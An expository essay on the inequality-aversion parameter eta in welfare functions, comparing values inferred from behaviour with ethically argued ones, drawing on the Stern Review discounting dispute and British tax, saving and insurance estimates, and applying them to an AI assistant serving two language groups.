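# Revealed versus ethically chosen inequality aversion in machine objectives

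## The inequality-aversion parameter and the ways to set it

Inequality aversion, which economists write as η (eta), is a number for how much more a gain should count when it goes to someone who has less. Economists need a value for it whenever a policy, such as a tax schedule, a foreign-aid budget or a cut in carbon emissions, has winners and losers at different incomes. Developers of AI systems that serve many users need one too. When they set a system's machine objective, the quantity they train or program it to maximize, they have to weigh good results for some users against poor results for others. There are two broad schools of thought on where the number should come from. One infers it from what people already do and say, in tax systems, aid budgets and surveys, and the other argues for a value on ethical grounds.

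Suppose a company can release only one of two versions of an assistant. It has two equally large groups of users, say speakers of a major language and speakers of a minor one, and it scores the quality of help each group gets from 0 to 1. The uneven version scores 0.9 for the major language and 0.4 for the minor one. The even version scores 0.6 and 0.55.

The uneven version is better on average, 0.65 against 0.575, but switching to the even version would raise the worse-served group by 0.15 and lower the better-served group by 0.30. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much more a unit of quality is worth at 0.4 than at 0.9, and we won't learn that from further testing of the assistant.

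### The formula

A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's incomes, utilities or scores into one number, so that outcomes can go in order from worst to best. Computer scientists mostly write theirs as a power mean. For n people with scores x₁ to xₙ and a chosen power p, it is

M = [(x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

When p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more, until at minus infinity only the lowest score matters. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores) replaces it there.

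Economists mostly use a form that Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970:

W = [x₁^(1−η) + x₂^(1−η) + … + xₙ^(1−η)] / (1 − η)

with a sum of logarithms at η = 1. One more unit for a person who has x adds x^(−η) to this total. That gives η its exact meaning, which Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, in *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy* (2024), state for consumption: when a person has 1 percent more, the social value of a further unit to that person falls by η percent. At η = 0 it doesn't fall at all, and distribution is a matter of indifference.

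The two formulas rank outcomes identically when p = 1 − η. Substituting 1 − η for p in the power mean makes the bracket equal to Atkinson's total multiplied by (1 − η)/n, and the outer power turns this into a quantity that rises whenever W rises. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) gives the same conversion. So a value of η from the tax literature has an exact counterpart in a machine-learning paper, at least mathematically. The results for the two assistants are as follows.

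| η | p | Kind of mean | Uneven (0.9, 0.4) | Even (0.6, 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | arithmetic (ranks by the sum) | 0.650 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 0 | geometric (ranks by the product) | 0.600 | 0.574 |
| 1.54 | −0.54 | no common name | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| 2 | −1 | harmonic | 0.554 | 0.574 |
| ∞ | −∞ | minimum | 0.400 | 0.550 |

The company releases the uneven version when the inequality-aversion parameter is below about 1.54, as it is at 0 and 1, and the even version when the parameter is higher, as it is at 2. The 1.54 threshold has no special significance.

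Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, explains the power mean, which the table reports, as an "equally distributed equivalent": the level that, if everyone had it, a judge would rate exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution. A judge with η = 2 would rate the uneven assistant as good as one that gave both groups 0.554. The uneven assistant's average is 0.65, so that judge treats about 15 percent of the average quality as lost to inequality. For the even version, the loss is about 0.2 percent.

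A company that simply averages over its users has still chosen an inequality aversion of zero (the row with η = 0). Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that using any unweighted average, including ordinary accuracy, already means taking a position on who should get what.

Cousins lists the conditions that lead to this family of formulas. A rule must count a higher score for anyone as an improvement and ignore which person has which score. Tiny changes in scores must never make the ranking jump. People whose scores are the same under both options must not influence the choice between them, and multiplying every score by the same number must leave the ranking unchanged. Any rule that meets all these conditions ranks outcomes as some power mean does. Adding the Pigou–Dalton principle, that moving scores closer to an unchanged average never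 makes things worse, limits p to at most 1, so η is zero or more.

These conditions fix the shape of the formula but leave η open from zero to infinity. They can also be disputed. The condition about multiplying every score makes only ratios count, and Creedy notes that other welfare functions respond to absolute gaps. In practice, the scores also have to be positive. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, compare an action that gives two people utilities of 3 and 0 with one that gives each of them 1. The sum favours the first action and the minimum favours the second. But because the first action leaves one person with zero, its power mean is zero for every η of 1 or more, however well the other person does.

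### The leaky bucket

Few people have a feel for what an η of 1.5 means. The usual aid is the leaky bucket, a transfer from richer to poorer in which part of the money is lost on the way. The economist Arthur Okun described it in 1975, and Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017) retell his original version in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*. One family earns $45,000 and four families earn $5,000 each. A tax takes $4,000 from the rich family, which would give each poor family $1,000 if nothing leaked. Some of it does leak, because administration costs money and because taxes and transfers weaken the incentive to work. Okun asked readers how large a leak they would accept. His own answer was 60 percent, which Gaspar and colleagues calculate corresponds to an η of about 0.43.

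The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let the giver have r times the recipient's income. Taking a small amount from the giver costs that amount times (giver's income)^(−η). Delivering a share s of it to the recipient is worth s times the amount times (recipient's income)^(−η). The two are equal when

s = r^(−η)

and the transfer is worth making if at least that share arrives. If the giver is five times as rich as the recipient, 45 cents of each dollar must arrive at η = 0.5, 20 cents at η = 1, and 4 cents at η = 2. The middle case is the easiest to remember. At η = 1 the share that must arrive is one over the income ratio, which means that a 1 percent gain counts the same for everybody, rich or poor.

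The differences between these values are larger than they look. If the giver is 25 times richer than the recipient, a judge whose η is 2 would approve a transfer even if 99.8 percent of the money were lost. Many people who call themselves egalitarian would object to that. Many would also object to a judge whose η is 0.5, who rejects a transfer from someone five times richer if more than about 55 percent of the money is lost.

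Switching from the uneven assistant to the even one is also a leaky-bucket transfer. It takes 0.30 from one group and gives 0.15 to the other, so half is lost. At the starting ratio of 0.9 to 0.4, the short rule gives a break-even η of about 0.85, well below the true 1.54, because the rule holds for small transfers and this one is large. By the end of the transfer the groups are at 0.6 and 0.55, and it would take an η of about 8 to justify losing half of the last small amount moved. At an η of 1.54, the gains from the early part of the transfer exactly offset the losses from the later part. The gap is smaller in Okun's case, where the short rule gives an η of 0.42, close to the exact figure because the tax was small relative to the incomes.

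### Two things that look like inequality aversion

The name also belongs to something else. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), set out to explain why people in laboratory games turn down money. In the ultimatum game one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Most proposers offer between 40 and 50 percent, and responders frequently refuse low offers. In the two-player form of the model, a player with payoff x facing another with payoff y has the utility

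U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

where α is the pain of being behind and β the usually smaller discomfort of being ahead. A player with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it to a poorer opponent. One with α = 4 would pay a dollar to make a richer opponent lose $1.25.

All of this concerns a player's own position. Fehr and Schmidt call it self-centred because players in the model don't care about inequality among the others. The company choosing between two assistants, however, belongs to neither group of users, so only inequality among others is at stake. No pair of values for α and β translates into an η, and Del Campo and colleagues set this literature aside as irrelevant to theirs.

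Risk aversion is harder to separate from inequality aversion because the mathematics is the same. Suppose one user faces a coin toss between an assistant of quality 0.9 and one of quality 0.4. If that user has a relative risk aversion of 2, the toss is exactly as good as a certain 0.554, which is also the figure in the table for η = 2. But the user who takes the gamble faces both prospects, whereas speakers of the minor language get 0.4 and somebody else gets 0.9. Gaspar and colleagues warn against using estimates of risk aversion as values of inequality aversion, and Del Campo and colleagues explain why. Risk aversion is a fact about an individual that researchers can in principle measure, while inequality aversion is a judgement about how to divide things between individuals.

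People seem to have separate attitudes to inequality and risk. Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, asked subjects to choose between imagined societies and between lotteries. Median relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3, and most subjects would also pay something to live in a more equal society. Surveys that don't measure risk aversion separately can blend the two, because a respondent who might end up anywhere in the imagined society has a selfish reason to prefer the equal one.

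Someone may still use one number for inequality between people, inequality between generations and differences between uncertain outcomes, on the view that all three deserve the same treatment. Del Campo and colleagues find that view appealing, but it is an ethical premise that needs its own defence. A third source of curvature is diminishing marginal utility, which means that an extra unit of income benefits a person less the richer the person is. It describes how income benefits each person, before anyone weighs one person's benefit against another's.

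### Where a value can come from

Del Campo and colleagues sort the evidence on η by origin. Revealed values come from actual choices. For example, a researcher takes an existing income tax and looks for the η at which that tax would be the best one available. Stated values come from hypothetical choices, such as answers to leaky-bucket questions in a survey. Both belong to the descriptive approach, which fits η to what people do or say they would do. The prescriptive approach starts from principles about fair distribution and derives the values of η that respect them. The Pigou–Dalton principle is the simplest example, and in its strict form it requires only that η be above zero.

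Pardeshi and colleagues apply the descriptive approach to algorithms, treating a policy maker's past decisions as data. Their motivating case is public health officials during the Covid-19 pandemic. They prove that a program can learn the power p from pairs of options and a record of which one the official preferred. If everyone's weight is known, the number of comparisons the program needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. Even a single comparison is informative in the example of the two assistants, where an observer can infer an η above 1.54 if the company releases the even version.

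That inference holds only if the company was trying to do what was good for its users. Perhaps it released the even version because the market for the minor language was growing, in which case the 1.54 doesn't measure its aversion to inequality. The same doubt applies to estimates from tax schedules. Del Campo and colleagues, who collect such estimates and think them useful, call it a "heroic assumption" that existing policies reflect what people believe is good. The prescriptive approach avoids this problem, but people who reason carefully about fairness start from different principles and reach different numbers, and the designer still has to choose one for the machine.

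A company can put off choosing η. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) observe in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that small changes in p sometimes lead to dramatically different policies, yet much of the existing work takes p as given. Their algorithm computes a small portfolio of policies in which, for every η from zero to infinity, at least one member achieves a set fraction of the best attainable welfare. In a public health example, three policies were enough for a fraction of 60 percent. For the two assistants, the even version alone is enough for a fraction of 88 percent, since it does worst at η = 0, where it reaches 0.575 against 0.65. The uneven version can drop to 73 percent. A cautious company might therefore release the even version without choosing an η. But someone would still have to defend the decision to guard against the worst case, and when a portfolio has several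 members, someone has to pick one.

Setting η in a machine objective raises the questions of whether it is more defensible to infer the value from behaviour or to argue for it, and who makes the decision in each case. When η is inferred, the decision is made by the legislators, donors or survey respondents whose choices went into the estimate, and in part by the researcher who selected the data. Whoever gets to say which argument won decides an argued value. Kim and colleagues leave the choice to "decision-makers", and Rosenfeld and Xu to a "social planner" who may be real or fictitious. For the assistant, it isn't obvious who would fill either role.

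## The dispute over discounting after the Stern Review

Economists studying climate change have already argued at length about whether to infer η from people's behaviour or choose it on ethical grounds. In October 2006 the British government released the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change by the economist Nicholas Stern. It recommended spending about 1 percent of world output a year, starting at once, to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Most earlier economic studies had favoured modest cuts at first and steeper ones decades later. The disagreement came largely from the discount rate, the percentage by which an analyst marks down costs and benefits for each year they lie in the future. The discount rate depends partly on η.

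### The Ramsey rule

The discount rate is the percentage by which next year's gain in consumption must exceed today's sacrifice for the trade to be worthwhile. *Discounting climate change* (Dasgupta, 2008) derives this rate from a social welfare function that adds up utility over the years. Average consumption in a year, C, gives a utility of C^(1−η)/(1−η), which is Atkinson's form again, and the analyst reduces that utility at a rate δ (delta) for each year of delay.

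Taking one unit from this year's consumption, C₀, costs C₀^(−η). Delivering 1 + d units next year adds (1 + d) · C₁^(−η) / (1 + δ). The two are equal when

1 + d = (1 + δ) · (C₁/C₀)^η

If consumption grows at the rate g, then C₁/C₀ is 1 + g, and for small rates the equation comes very close to

d = δ + ηg

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who developed a theory of optimal saving in 1928. It contains two reasons for discounting. The rate of pure time preference, δ, discounts well-being only because it comes later. The product ηg discounts extra consumption because the people who get it will be richer. Raising δ always favours the present, but raising η favours the present only when consumption is growing, and favours the future when it is shrinking. With δ at zero, η at 2 and consumption falling by 1 percent a year, the discount rate is −2 percent, so a unit of consumption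 next year counts for more than a unit now.

The rule is a version of the leaky bucket in which the giver is poorer than the recipient and the transfer grows on the way, because investments earn a return. If consumption grows by 1.3 percent a year, people a century from now will be about 3.6 times as rich as people today. With δ at zero, giving up a dollar today is worthwhile only if it provides them with at least $3.60 at η = 1, or about $13 at η = 2.

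### What Stern and Nordhaus chose

Kelleher (2017), in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, traces the labels "descriptive" and "prescriptive" to a 1996 chapter by Kenneth Arrow and co-authors in a report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Economists who take the prescriptive approach choose one or more terms of the Ramsey rule on ethical grounds. Those who take the descriptive approach match the discount rate to actual market returns. Kelleher notes that the labels are imperfect because economists of both kinds recommend policies.

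The Stern Review became the standard example of the prescriptive approach. It set δ at 0.1 percent a year, arguing that a future generation, if it exists, has the same claim on our ethical attention as the present one. The 0.1 percent allows only for the chance of human extinction, a risk of nearly 10 percent over a century. With η at 1 and growth at 1.3 percent, the discount rate is 1.4 percent.

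In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves collects other arguments for a δ of zero. In one, a woman named Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and nobody else would be affected. It seems better for her to live later, yet a positive δ can rank the earlier life higher.

Although the Stern Review is the best-known prescriptive study, it used a descriptive value for η, the only parameter that concerns inequality. According to Dasgupta, Stern took η = 1 from studies of consumer behaviour but ignored consumer behaviour when choosing δ, which was "neither good economics nor good philosophy".

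William Nordhaus, who had been building economic models of climate change for three decades, objected to setting the discount rate on ethical grounds. Money spent on the climate could go into other investments, so he took the real return on those investments as the benchmark and considered the rates that philosophers or the British government find acceptable irrelevant. The analyst sets the discount rate equal to the market return, then looks for values of δ and η that reproduce it. Commentators attribute rates of about 4 to 6 percent to Nordhaus, depending on the publication and the growth forecast.

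These seemingly small differences compound over time. A loss of $1 million a century from now counts as about $250,000 today at 1.4 percent and about $2,500 at 6 percent.

### How much depends on δ and how much on η

Dasgupta's 2006 comment on the Review, *Accounting for well-being*, compared the carbon prices from Nordhaus's model and the Review's. A carbon price here is the damage done by one more ton of emissions, in today's money. Nordhaus's model gave about $13 a ton, with a δ that started at 3 percent and fell to about 1 percent over 300 years. The Review's central case gave about $310. Using the Review's δ of 0.1 percent in Nordhaus's model raised its price to about $150, and also making a somewhat more pessimistic assumption about the worst case raised it to $400.

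Changing δ alone therefore multiplied the price by more than 11, and other differences between the models account for the remaining factor of two. Dasgupta concluded that the Review's call for strong action followed more from its values for δ and η than from new climate science. An earlier study by the economist William Cline supports this, having reached similar conclusions in 1992 with a δ of zero and an η of 1.5. But η was 1 in both Nordhaus's model and the Review, so the three prices do not show the effect of changing η.

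A simpler calculation by the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman does bring η in. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, imagines spending 1 percent of output now to prevent damage worth 5 percent of output in a century. Output will have grown by then, so the damage grows with it, and the ratio of benefit to cost is

5 · exp(−100 · [δ + (η − 1)g])

When η = 1, the growth term vanishes, so only the tiny δ makes a given percentage of income worth less at later dates. Stern's values give a ratio of 4.5. Weitzman guessed that most economists would accept a "trio of twos": δ and g of 2 percent and an η of 2, which give a discount rate of 6 percent. With those values the ratio is about 0.1, and the project fails badly.

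Weitzman changed both parameters at once. If only η rises to 2, with growth at 2 percent and δ still at 0.1 percent, the ratio is 0.61. If only δ rises to 2 percent and η stays at 1, it is 0.68. Either change alone is enough to reject the project, so in this calculation the dispute over inequality aversion matters as much as the dispute over time preference.

Weitzman also objected to the Stern Review's method. A δ near zero overrides the preference for the present that people show in their everyday saving, and an η of 1 is at the bottom of most economists' range. Weitzman thought it paternalistic for economists to substitute such values for the ones that society reveals, as if they had confused their own taste for apples over oranges with other people's.

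In the same review, Weitzman thought that spending on the climate was mainly insurance against a small chance of catastrophe, and that some of the Stern Review's conclusions might stand on that basis. Stern (2008), in *The Economics of Climate Change*, also based the case for action on risk. He gave formal models a supplementary role because their results depend so much on ethical assumptions and on guesses about growth over centuries. If greenhouse gases settled at 750 parts per million, for example, there would be roughly an even chance of eventual warming above 5°C. Both men could therefore support early action without agreeing on δ and η, but such agreement is possible only when some outcome is so bad that it is unacceptable under a wide range of values.

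### One return and two unknowns

Nordhaus's method requires the analyst to infer two parameters of the Ramsey rule from a single market return, which cannot determine both. Dasgupta makes this point in general terms. For example, if consumption grows by 2 percent a year and capital returns 5.5 percent, all four pairs in the table fit exactly. The last column gives the share of a small transfer that must reach the recipient when the giver is five times as rich.

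| δ | η | Rate at 2% growth | Rate at 1% growth | Rate at −1% growth | Share that must arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 0 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 100% |
| 3.5% | 1 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | 3.5% | −0.5% | 4% |
| 0% | 2.75 | 5.5% | 2.75% | −2.75% | 1.2% |

The choice among these pairs of δ and η does not affect climate policy as long as growth stays at 2 percent. It matters a lot if growth changes, and even more if someone takes η out of the Ramsey rule and uses it to distribute resources among people alive now. Nordhaus himself moved between such pairs. His 1994 model used a δ of 3 percent and an η of 1, and by 2008 he had raised η to 2 and lowered δ, as Greaves tabulates.

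More data could in principle separate the two. If the return were 5.5 percent when growth was 2 percent and 3.5 percent when growth was 1 percent, only the third pair would fit. Dasgupta doubts that such estimates would mean much. If an analyst takes one parameter from a different kind of study, the two studies may not have measured consistent things, and even thoughtful households probably don't maximize the sum from which the rule is derived. Private returns are also a poor guide when the subject is pollution, because an investment that burns a lot of fuel can earn its owner a profit while its return to society is negative.

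It also isn't obvious which market return to use, so even an economist who wants to be purely descriptive has to choose which behaviour to describe. Quiggin (2006), in *Stern and the critics on discounting*, points out that safe bonds have usually paid between 1 and 2 percent after inflation. Consumption per person has grown at about the same pace, so bond returns fit a δ of zero and an η of 1, which is almost exactly Stern's pair. Shares have returned 6 to 8 percent, which fits Nordhaus's values much better. The standard model predicts a gap of at most half a percentage point between the two returns, a mismatch economists call the equity premium puzzle. A very high η would explain the gap, because η also measures aversion to risk in this model, but it would push the predicted return on safe bonds even further above the actual one. Quiggin concludes that no single pair of δ and η fits both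 how people act on time and risk and what they think about redistribution.

### Dasgupta's objection to η = 1

Dasgupta accepted Stern's δ and attacked the η. The argument runs through a very simple economy in which wealth earns a fixed return of 4 percent and consumption grows only because people save. If they save a share s of output, wealth and consumption grow at s times 4 percent. On the best possible path the discount rate equals the return, because otherwise saving a little more or a little less would be an improvement. The Ramsey rule then puts growth at (4 − δ)/η percent, so that

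s = (4 − δ) / (4η)

With Stern's values for η and δ, the best saving rate is 97.5 percent of output, while the British were saving about 15 percent. Dasgupta found it absurd that a generation should impoverish itself for far richer descendants, and took the result as proof that η = 1 shows little concern for equality. The rate falls to about 49 percent at η = 2, 32 percent at η = 3 and 24 percent at η = 4. In a 2008 paper, Dasgupta therefore recommended setting η between 2 and 4, with δ close to zero.

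A higher δ would lower the saving rate just as well. With Nordhaus's 3 percent and an η of 1, the formula gives 25 percent. Dasgupta rejected a higher δ because it treats later people as less important, whereas a higher η only gives less weight to gains for the rich. The saving argument therefore supports a high η only for someone who has already settled δ on other grounds.

Quiggin replied that Dasgupta's simple economy leaves out technical progress, the source of most growth, and that much less saving is needed if people will be richer anyway. The economist Cameron Hepburn, writing in Resources, similarly thinks that low discount rates would have required our ancestors to save more than they did, but not ruinously more. Dasgupta had left out technical progress on purpose. Wealth in the model already includes skills, knowledge and natural resources, so any rise in productivity must come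 from investing in one of them. Dasgupta answered the complaint that the model was artificial by saying that large climate models are too complicated for anyone to tell which parameter is responsible for a result.

Quiggin also replied that an unlimited supply of safe projects returning 4 percent can't exist while safe bonds pay 1 to 2 percent. The model is therefore unrealistic, but the problem remains, because even at a return of 2 percent the formula gives a saving rate of 95 percent. Technical progress is the stronger answer. If it accounts for most growth, the 97.5 percent figure is no reason to reject η = 1, though η = 1 still gives rather little protection to a poor generation with rich descendants.

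There is also a philosophical answer to the excessive-sacrifice objection. Kelleher and Wagner (2018), in *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics*, observe that the objection treats a ranking of outcomes as an instruction. Five people alive and one dead is a better outcome than one alive and five dead, but it doesn't follow that a surgeon may kill one person for organs that would save five. Similarly, a world in which the present generation saves nearly everything might rank highest without anyone having a duty to bring it about. Philosophers who defend a δ of zero often mean only to rank outcomes.

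### Five approaches to one rate

Kelleher suspects that many disputes about "the" discount rate are between people with different tasks, and distinguishes three descriptive approaches from two prescriptive ones.

Opportunity-cost descriptivism is the view that a climate project should be judged against what the same money would earn in the market. Suppose a project costs $100 today and delivers $1,000 of benefits in a century. Invested at 6 percent, the $100 would grow to more than $30,000, so the project looks wasteful. Kelleher, drawing on the philosopher John Broome, rejects this use of the market rate because most private investment adds to emissions and its return leaves out the damage. To correct the return, we would need to know how to value damage at different dates, which is what the discount rate was supposed to provide.

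Greaves keeps a limited role for market comparisons by separating two decisions. The Ramsey rule determines whether a project is better than consuming the money now. But a project that passes this test may still be worse than another investment, so deciding whether it is the best available requires comparing it with what other investments would yield, after counting their side effects.

Kelleher next considers Goulder–Williams descriptivism, named after the economists Lawrence Goulder and Roberton Williams. It aims to find policies whose winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If future people gain from emission cuts and present people pay for them, the market rate is the right one for checking whether compensation is possible, since a compensation fund would earn that rate. Kelleher thinks this may have been Nordhaus's actual aim, and quotes a United States government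 working group that gave it as a reason for using market rates in 2010. But the compensation test has well-known defects. It doesn't require anyone to pay the compensation, the usual way of measuring gains and losses doesn't reliably show that compensation is possible, and sometimes both a change and its reversal pass. Kelleher rejects this approach too.

The remaining descriptive approach, revealed-ranking descriptivism, uses market behaviour to rank outcomes by the preferences of people alive now. Kelleher reads Weitzman as taking this approach. The prescriptive approaches differ over which ethical considerations the ranking should include. Stern, on Kelleher's reading, ranks outcomes only by how much good they contain and treats rights and justice separately. Dasgupta wants the ranking to include every ethical consideration.

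Kelleher holds that these last three approaches are compatible. One person could use three different rates to find out what the present generation prefers, which outcome contains the most good, and which outcome is best all things considered. That clears up some confusion, but a government that sets a carbon tax needs a single figure, so it has to decide which of the three tasks the tax is for. Stern and Weitzman still disagree about that choice, because they disagree about whose judgement public policy should follow.

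Kelleher and Wagner defend ethical argument about discounting by examining where the Ramsey rule comes from. The rule exists only because the social welfare function adds up utilities, and economists justify the adding up with axioms. One standard set of axioms largely rules out any effect of consumption at one time on the value of consumption at another, and ordinary people's preferences easily violate it. Economists therefore accept such axioms because they seem reasonable, without evidence that people's behaviour conforms to them. Kelleher and Wagner ask why economists may use moral reasoning to choose the function's form but breach professional discipline if they use it to choose the parameters.

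Someone like Nordhaus, who derided Stern's outlook as "Government House utilitarianism", could answer that we should, on moral grounds, respect people's revealed preferences, just as we respect their votes. Kelleher and Wagner find this initially plausible but borrow Broome's response that citizens of a democracy also argue with one another about how to vote, and an economist who offers moral reasons is joining that argument. They accept the mixed approach, which takes axioms from ethics and parameters from behaviour, as a legitimate form of economics, but deny that its result is a recommendation, since one can always ask why existing preferences should decide policy. That conclusion seems right, though it doesn't rule out descriptive values. Even in a formula chosen for ethical reasons, an estimate of η from behaviour may still be the best value to use.

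The method of Pardeshi and colleagues, which learns p from past choices, is mixed in the same sense.

### From generations to people alive at the same time

The same mathematics applies to inequality between people living at the same time. Quiggin illustrates this with round figures from the Review. Average world income was about $7,000 a person and was projected to reach about $100,000 by 2100. At η = 1 and with no pure time preference, it is just worth giving up $70 today to add $1,000 to an income in 2100. By the same arithmetic, it is just worth taking $1,000 from someone who has $100,000 today if $70 of it reaches someone who has $7,000.

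Dasgupta's method of testing a value of η by working out what it implies in a simple case also carries over. Dasgupta compares a person who lives on $360 a year with one on $36,000. At η = 2, a 1 percent loss for the poor person is as bad as a 50 percent loss for the rich one. At η = 3, it is as bad as a 93 percent loss. Dasgupta suspects that few people would accept even the first trade-off, but gives the test little weight because our intuitions about transfers also reflect worries about incentives.

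In a growing economy, a high η spares the present generation from having to save for richer descendants, but among people alive now it implies enormous transfers to the poor. Dasgupta reports a similar objection from the economist Thomas Schelling, that rich countries' concern for future generations is hard to reconcile with their small foreign-aid budgets. Dasgupta answered that rich countries are responsible for much of the climate damage, whereas they didn't cause all of today's poverty and can do little about bad government abroad. Responsibility is a good reason to treat the cases differently, but it isn't part of η. A designer who copies η from climate economics therefore risks using a value that looks reasonable for saving but unreasonable for redistribution.

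Pure time preference has no natural place in the problem of the two assistants. Its counterpart would be a rule that one language group's quality counts for less merely because of which group it is, which would violate the condition that a welfare function ignore who has which score. That leaves only η to choose. This seems to favor the descriptive approach, since one observed price would now be enough to determine η.

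The Ramsey rule can be compared with market data because people trade consumption now for consumption later, and the interest rate is the price of that trade. No market sets a price for equality between people. Greaves notes a related difference, that investment can give future people more than present people give up, while nothing similar happens when we move resources between people at one time. Some of the resources are usually lost in those transfers, and we can't infer from the size of the loss how large a loss anyone ought to accept.

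One proposed compromise on discounting also lacks a clear basis when applied to people alive now. In Resources, Hepburn gives Stern's 1.4 percent and the critics' 6 percent equal odds and averages the present value of damage a century away. The average is equivalent to discounting at a single rate of about 2 percent, because at 6 percent the damage counts for almost nothing and nearly all of the average comes from the lower rate. The calculation uses today's dollar as its unit, which is natural when today's people are deciding what to pay, but neither person's dollar is the obvious unit for comparing two people alive now. Suppose one is 25 times as rich as the other and η is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. Averaging the value of the rich person's dollar, measured in the poor person's, gives an effective η of about 0.7, while averaging the value of the poor person's dollar, measured in the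 rich person's, gives about 1.8.

Kelleher and Wagner's distinction between a ranking and a recommendation is also harder to maintain in a machine. A minister can read an economist's ranking and then weigh it against rights, promises and political limits. An AI system that maximizes its objective acts on the ranking directly, unless its designers add separate constraints or have people review what it does. Without these safeguards, the system will try to carry out any absurd implication of the chosen η.

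A company that wants a descriptive η for its assistant can look up the yield on a government bond, but that yield measures how much investors are paid to wait. There is no market rate for how much quality speakers of a major language would give up to improve quality for speakers of a minor one.

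## What markets, taxes and foreign aid imply

Economists estimate a revealed value of η from behaviour that comes close to showing how much people would give up for equality. Some study how people save or insure their own money. Others study government choices that affect whole populations, mainly on income tax and foreign aid. The estimates range from about 0.2 to more than 3, and much of that spread comes from the assumptions researchers must make to infer η from behaviour.

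### Saving, insurance and food

A person's choices show how quickly extra money loses value to them. If it loses value quickly, they will dislike large swings in spending, so they will save in good years and pay to avoid a big loss.

Estimates from saving use the Ramsey rule, which implies that people plan for their consumption to grow at the rate (r − δ)/η, where r is the interest rate. When the interest rate rises by one percentage point, people put off some spending, and consumption growth rises by 1/η points. A researcher can therefore estimate η without knowing δ by tracking interest rates and consumption growth over many years, which a single market return doesn't allow. Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, did this with British data from 1975 to 2011. They found that consumption growth rose by about 0.63 points for each point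 of interest, which implies an η of 1.58.

The method assumes that people can borrow and lend freely. A family that can't get a loan won't spend more when interest rates fall, and in the data this looks like a high η. Earlier British studies found that the relation between interest rates and growth shifted over time, which is unsurprising given the oil shocks, record inflation and financial deregulation of those years. Groom and Maddison tested for a shift in 1993 and found none.

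In Groom and Maddison's insurance model, people leave a fraction λ/η of their wealth uninsured, where λ is the insurer's mark-up over the claims it pays. At a mark-up of 40 percent, someone with an η of 2 leaves 20 percent uninsured and someone with an η of 4 leaves 10 percent. British insurance data gave an estimate of 2.19 for η. Groom and Maddison couldn't observe how much cover people held, so they used claims instead and assumed that the risk of loss never changed. They also estimated η from the demand for food, which determines η if people's enjoyment of food doesn't depend on what else they buy. That gave 3.57, with a standard error of 2.19, which is too imprecise to be of much use.

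These are all facts about individuals, and they determine society's η only if social welfare is the sum of individual utilities. Suppose the saving figure is right and a typical Briton's marginal utility falls by 1.58 percent for each 1 percent of extra consumption. A utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by total utility, would then use 1.58, because for a utilitarian the only reason to favour the poor is that money does them more good. Someone who also gives more weight to gains in utility for people whose lives are going badly would want a higher number, and saving data can't be used to work out how much higher.

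Economists disagree about how much this matters. Del Campo and colleagues' review excluded every study that relied on consumer demand, saving or risk aversion alone. Groom and Maddison included such evidence because the Ramsey framework uses one number for saving, risk and inequality, and they wanted to know whether the separate estimates agree.

### Equal sacrifice

Income tax is closer to the subject, because a government sets it for rich and poor together. The oldest way to get η from a tax schedule starts from a maxim that John Stuart Mill wrote down in 1848, that equality of taxation means equality of sacrifice. Suppose the tax costs every taxpayer the same amount of utility. For a person with income Y who pays tax T,

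U(Y) − U(Y − T) = k

with the same k at every income. If U has Atkinson's form, then asking how each side changes as income rises gives

Y^(−η) = (1 − marginal rate) · (Y − T)^(−η)

where the marginal rate is the tax on the last unit earned. Dividing through and taking logarithms gives

η = ln(1 − marginal rate) / ln(1 − average rate)

If someone pays 40 percent tax on their last pound of income and 25 percent overall, the implied η is about 1.78. Under a flat tax the two rates are equal, so η is 1. Under a poll tax, where everyone pays the same sum, the marginal rate is zero and so is η.

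The formula's result therefore depends on how steeply a tax rises with income, not on how much revenue it raises. Countries with flat taxes of 10 percent and 60 percent both get an η of 1, even if the second spends all the revenue on its poorest citizens. Counting benefits as negative taxes doesn't fix this. People who receive more than they pay make no sacrifice, and for them the formula usually gives a negative η.

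Groom and Maddison applied the method to British earnings in nine tax years between 2000 and 2010 and got 1.52. They weighted each earnings band by its number of taxpayers, so that a few people on nearly £2 million would not count as much as a crowded middle band. Without the weights, the figure is 1.27. They also counted National Insurance contributions, a charge on earnings that once paid for a worker's own benefits, as a tax. Economists disagree about this, and leaving the contributions out raises the weighted figure to 1.63. If the giver is five times as rich as the recipient, the share of a transfer that must arrive is 13 percent at 1.27 and 7 percent at 1.63.

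For a British worker on the average wage, the implied η fell steeply after the Second World War and then settled, averaging 1.45 between 1948 and 2007. In an earlier study of 20 rich countries that Groom and Maddison cite, the values range from 1 in Ireland to 1.79 in Austria.

This range is fairly narrow, but it depends on the assumption that the tax imposes equal sacrifices, which nobody can test without already having the utility function that the method is supposed to find. The method also ignores work incentives. If a government wants a steeper schedule but holds back because people would earn less, the formula gives an η that is too low.

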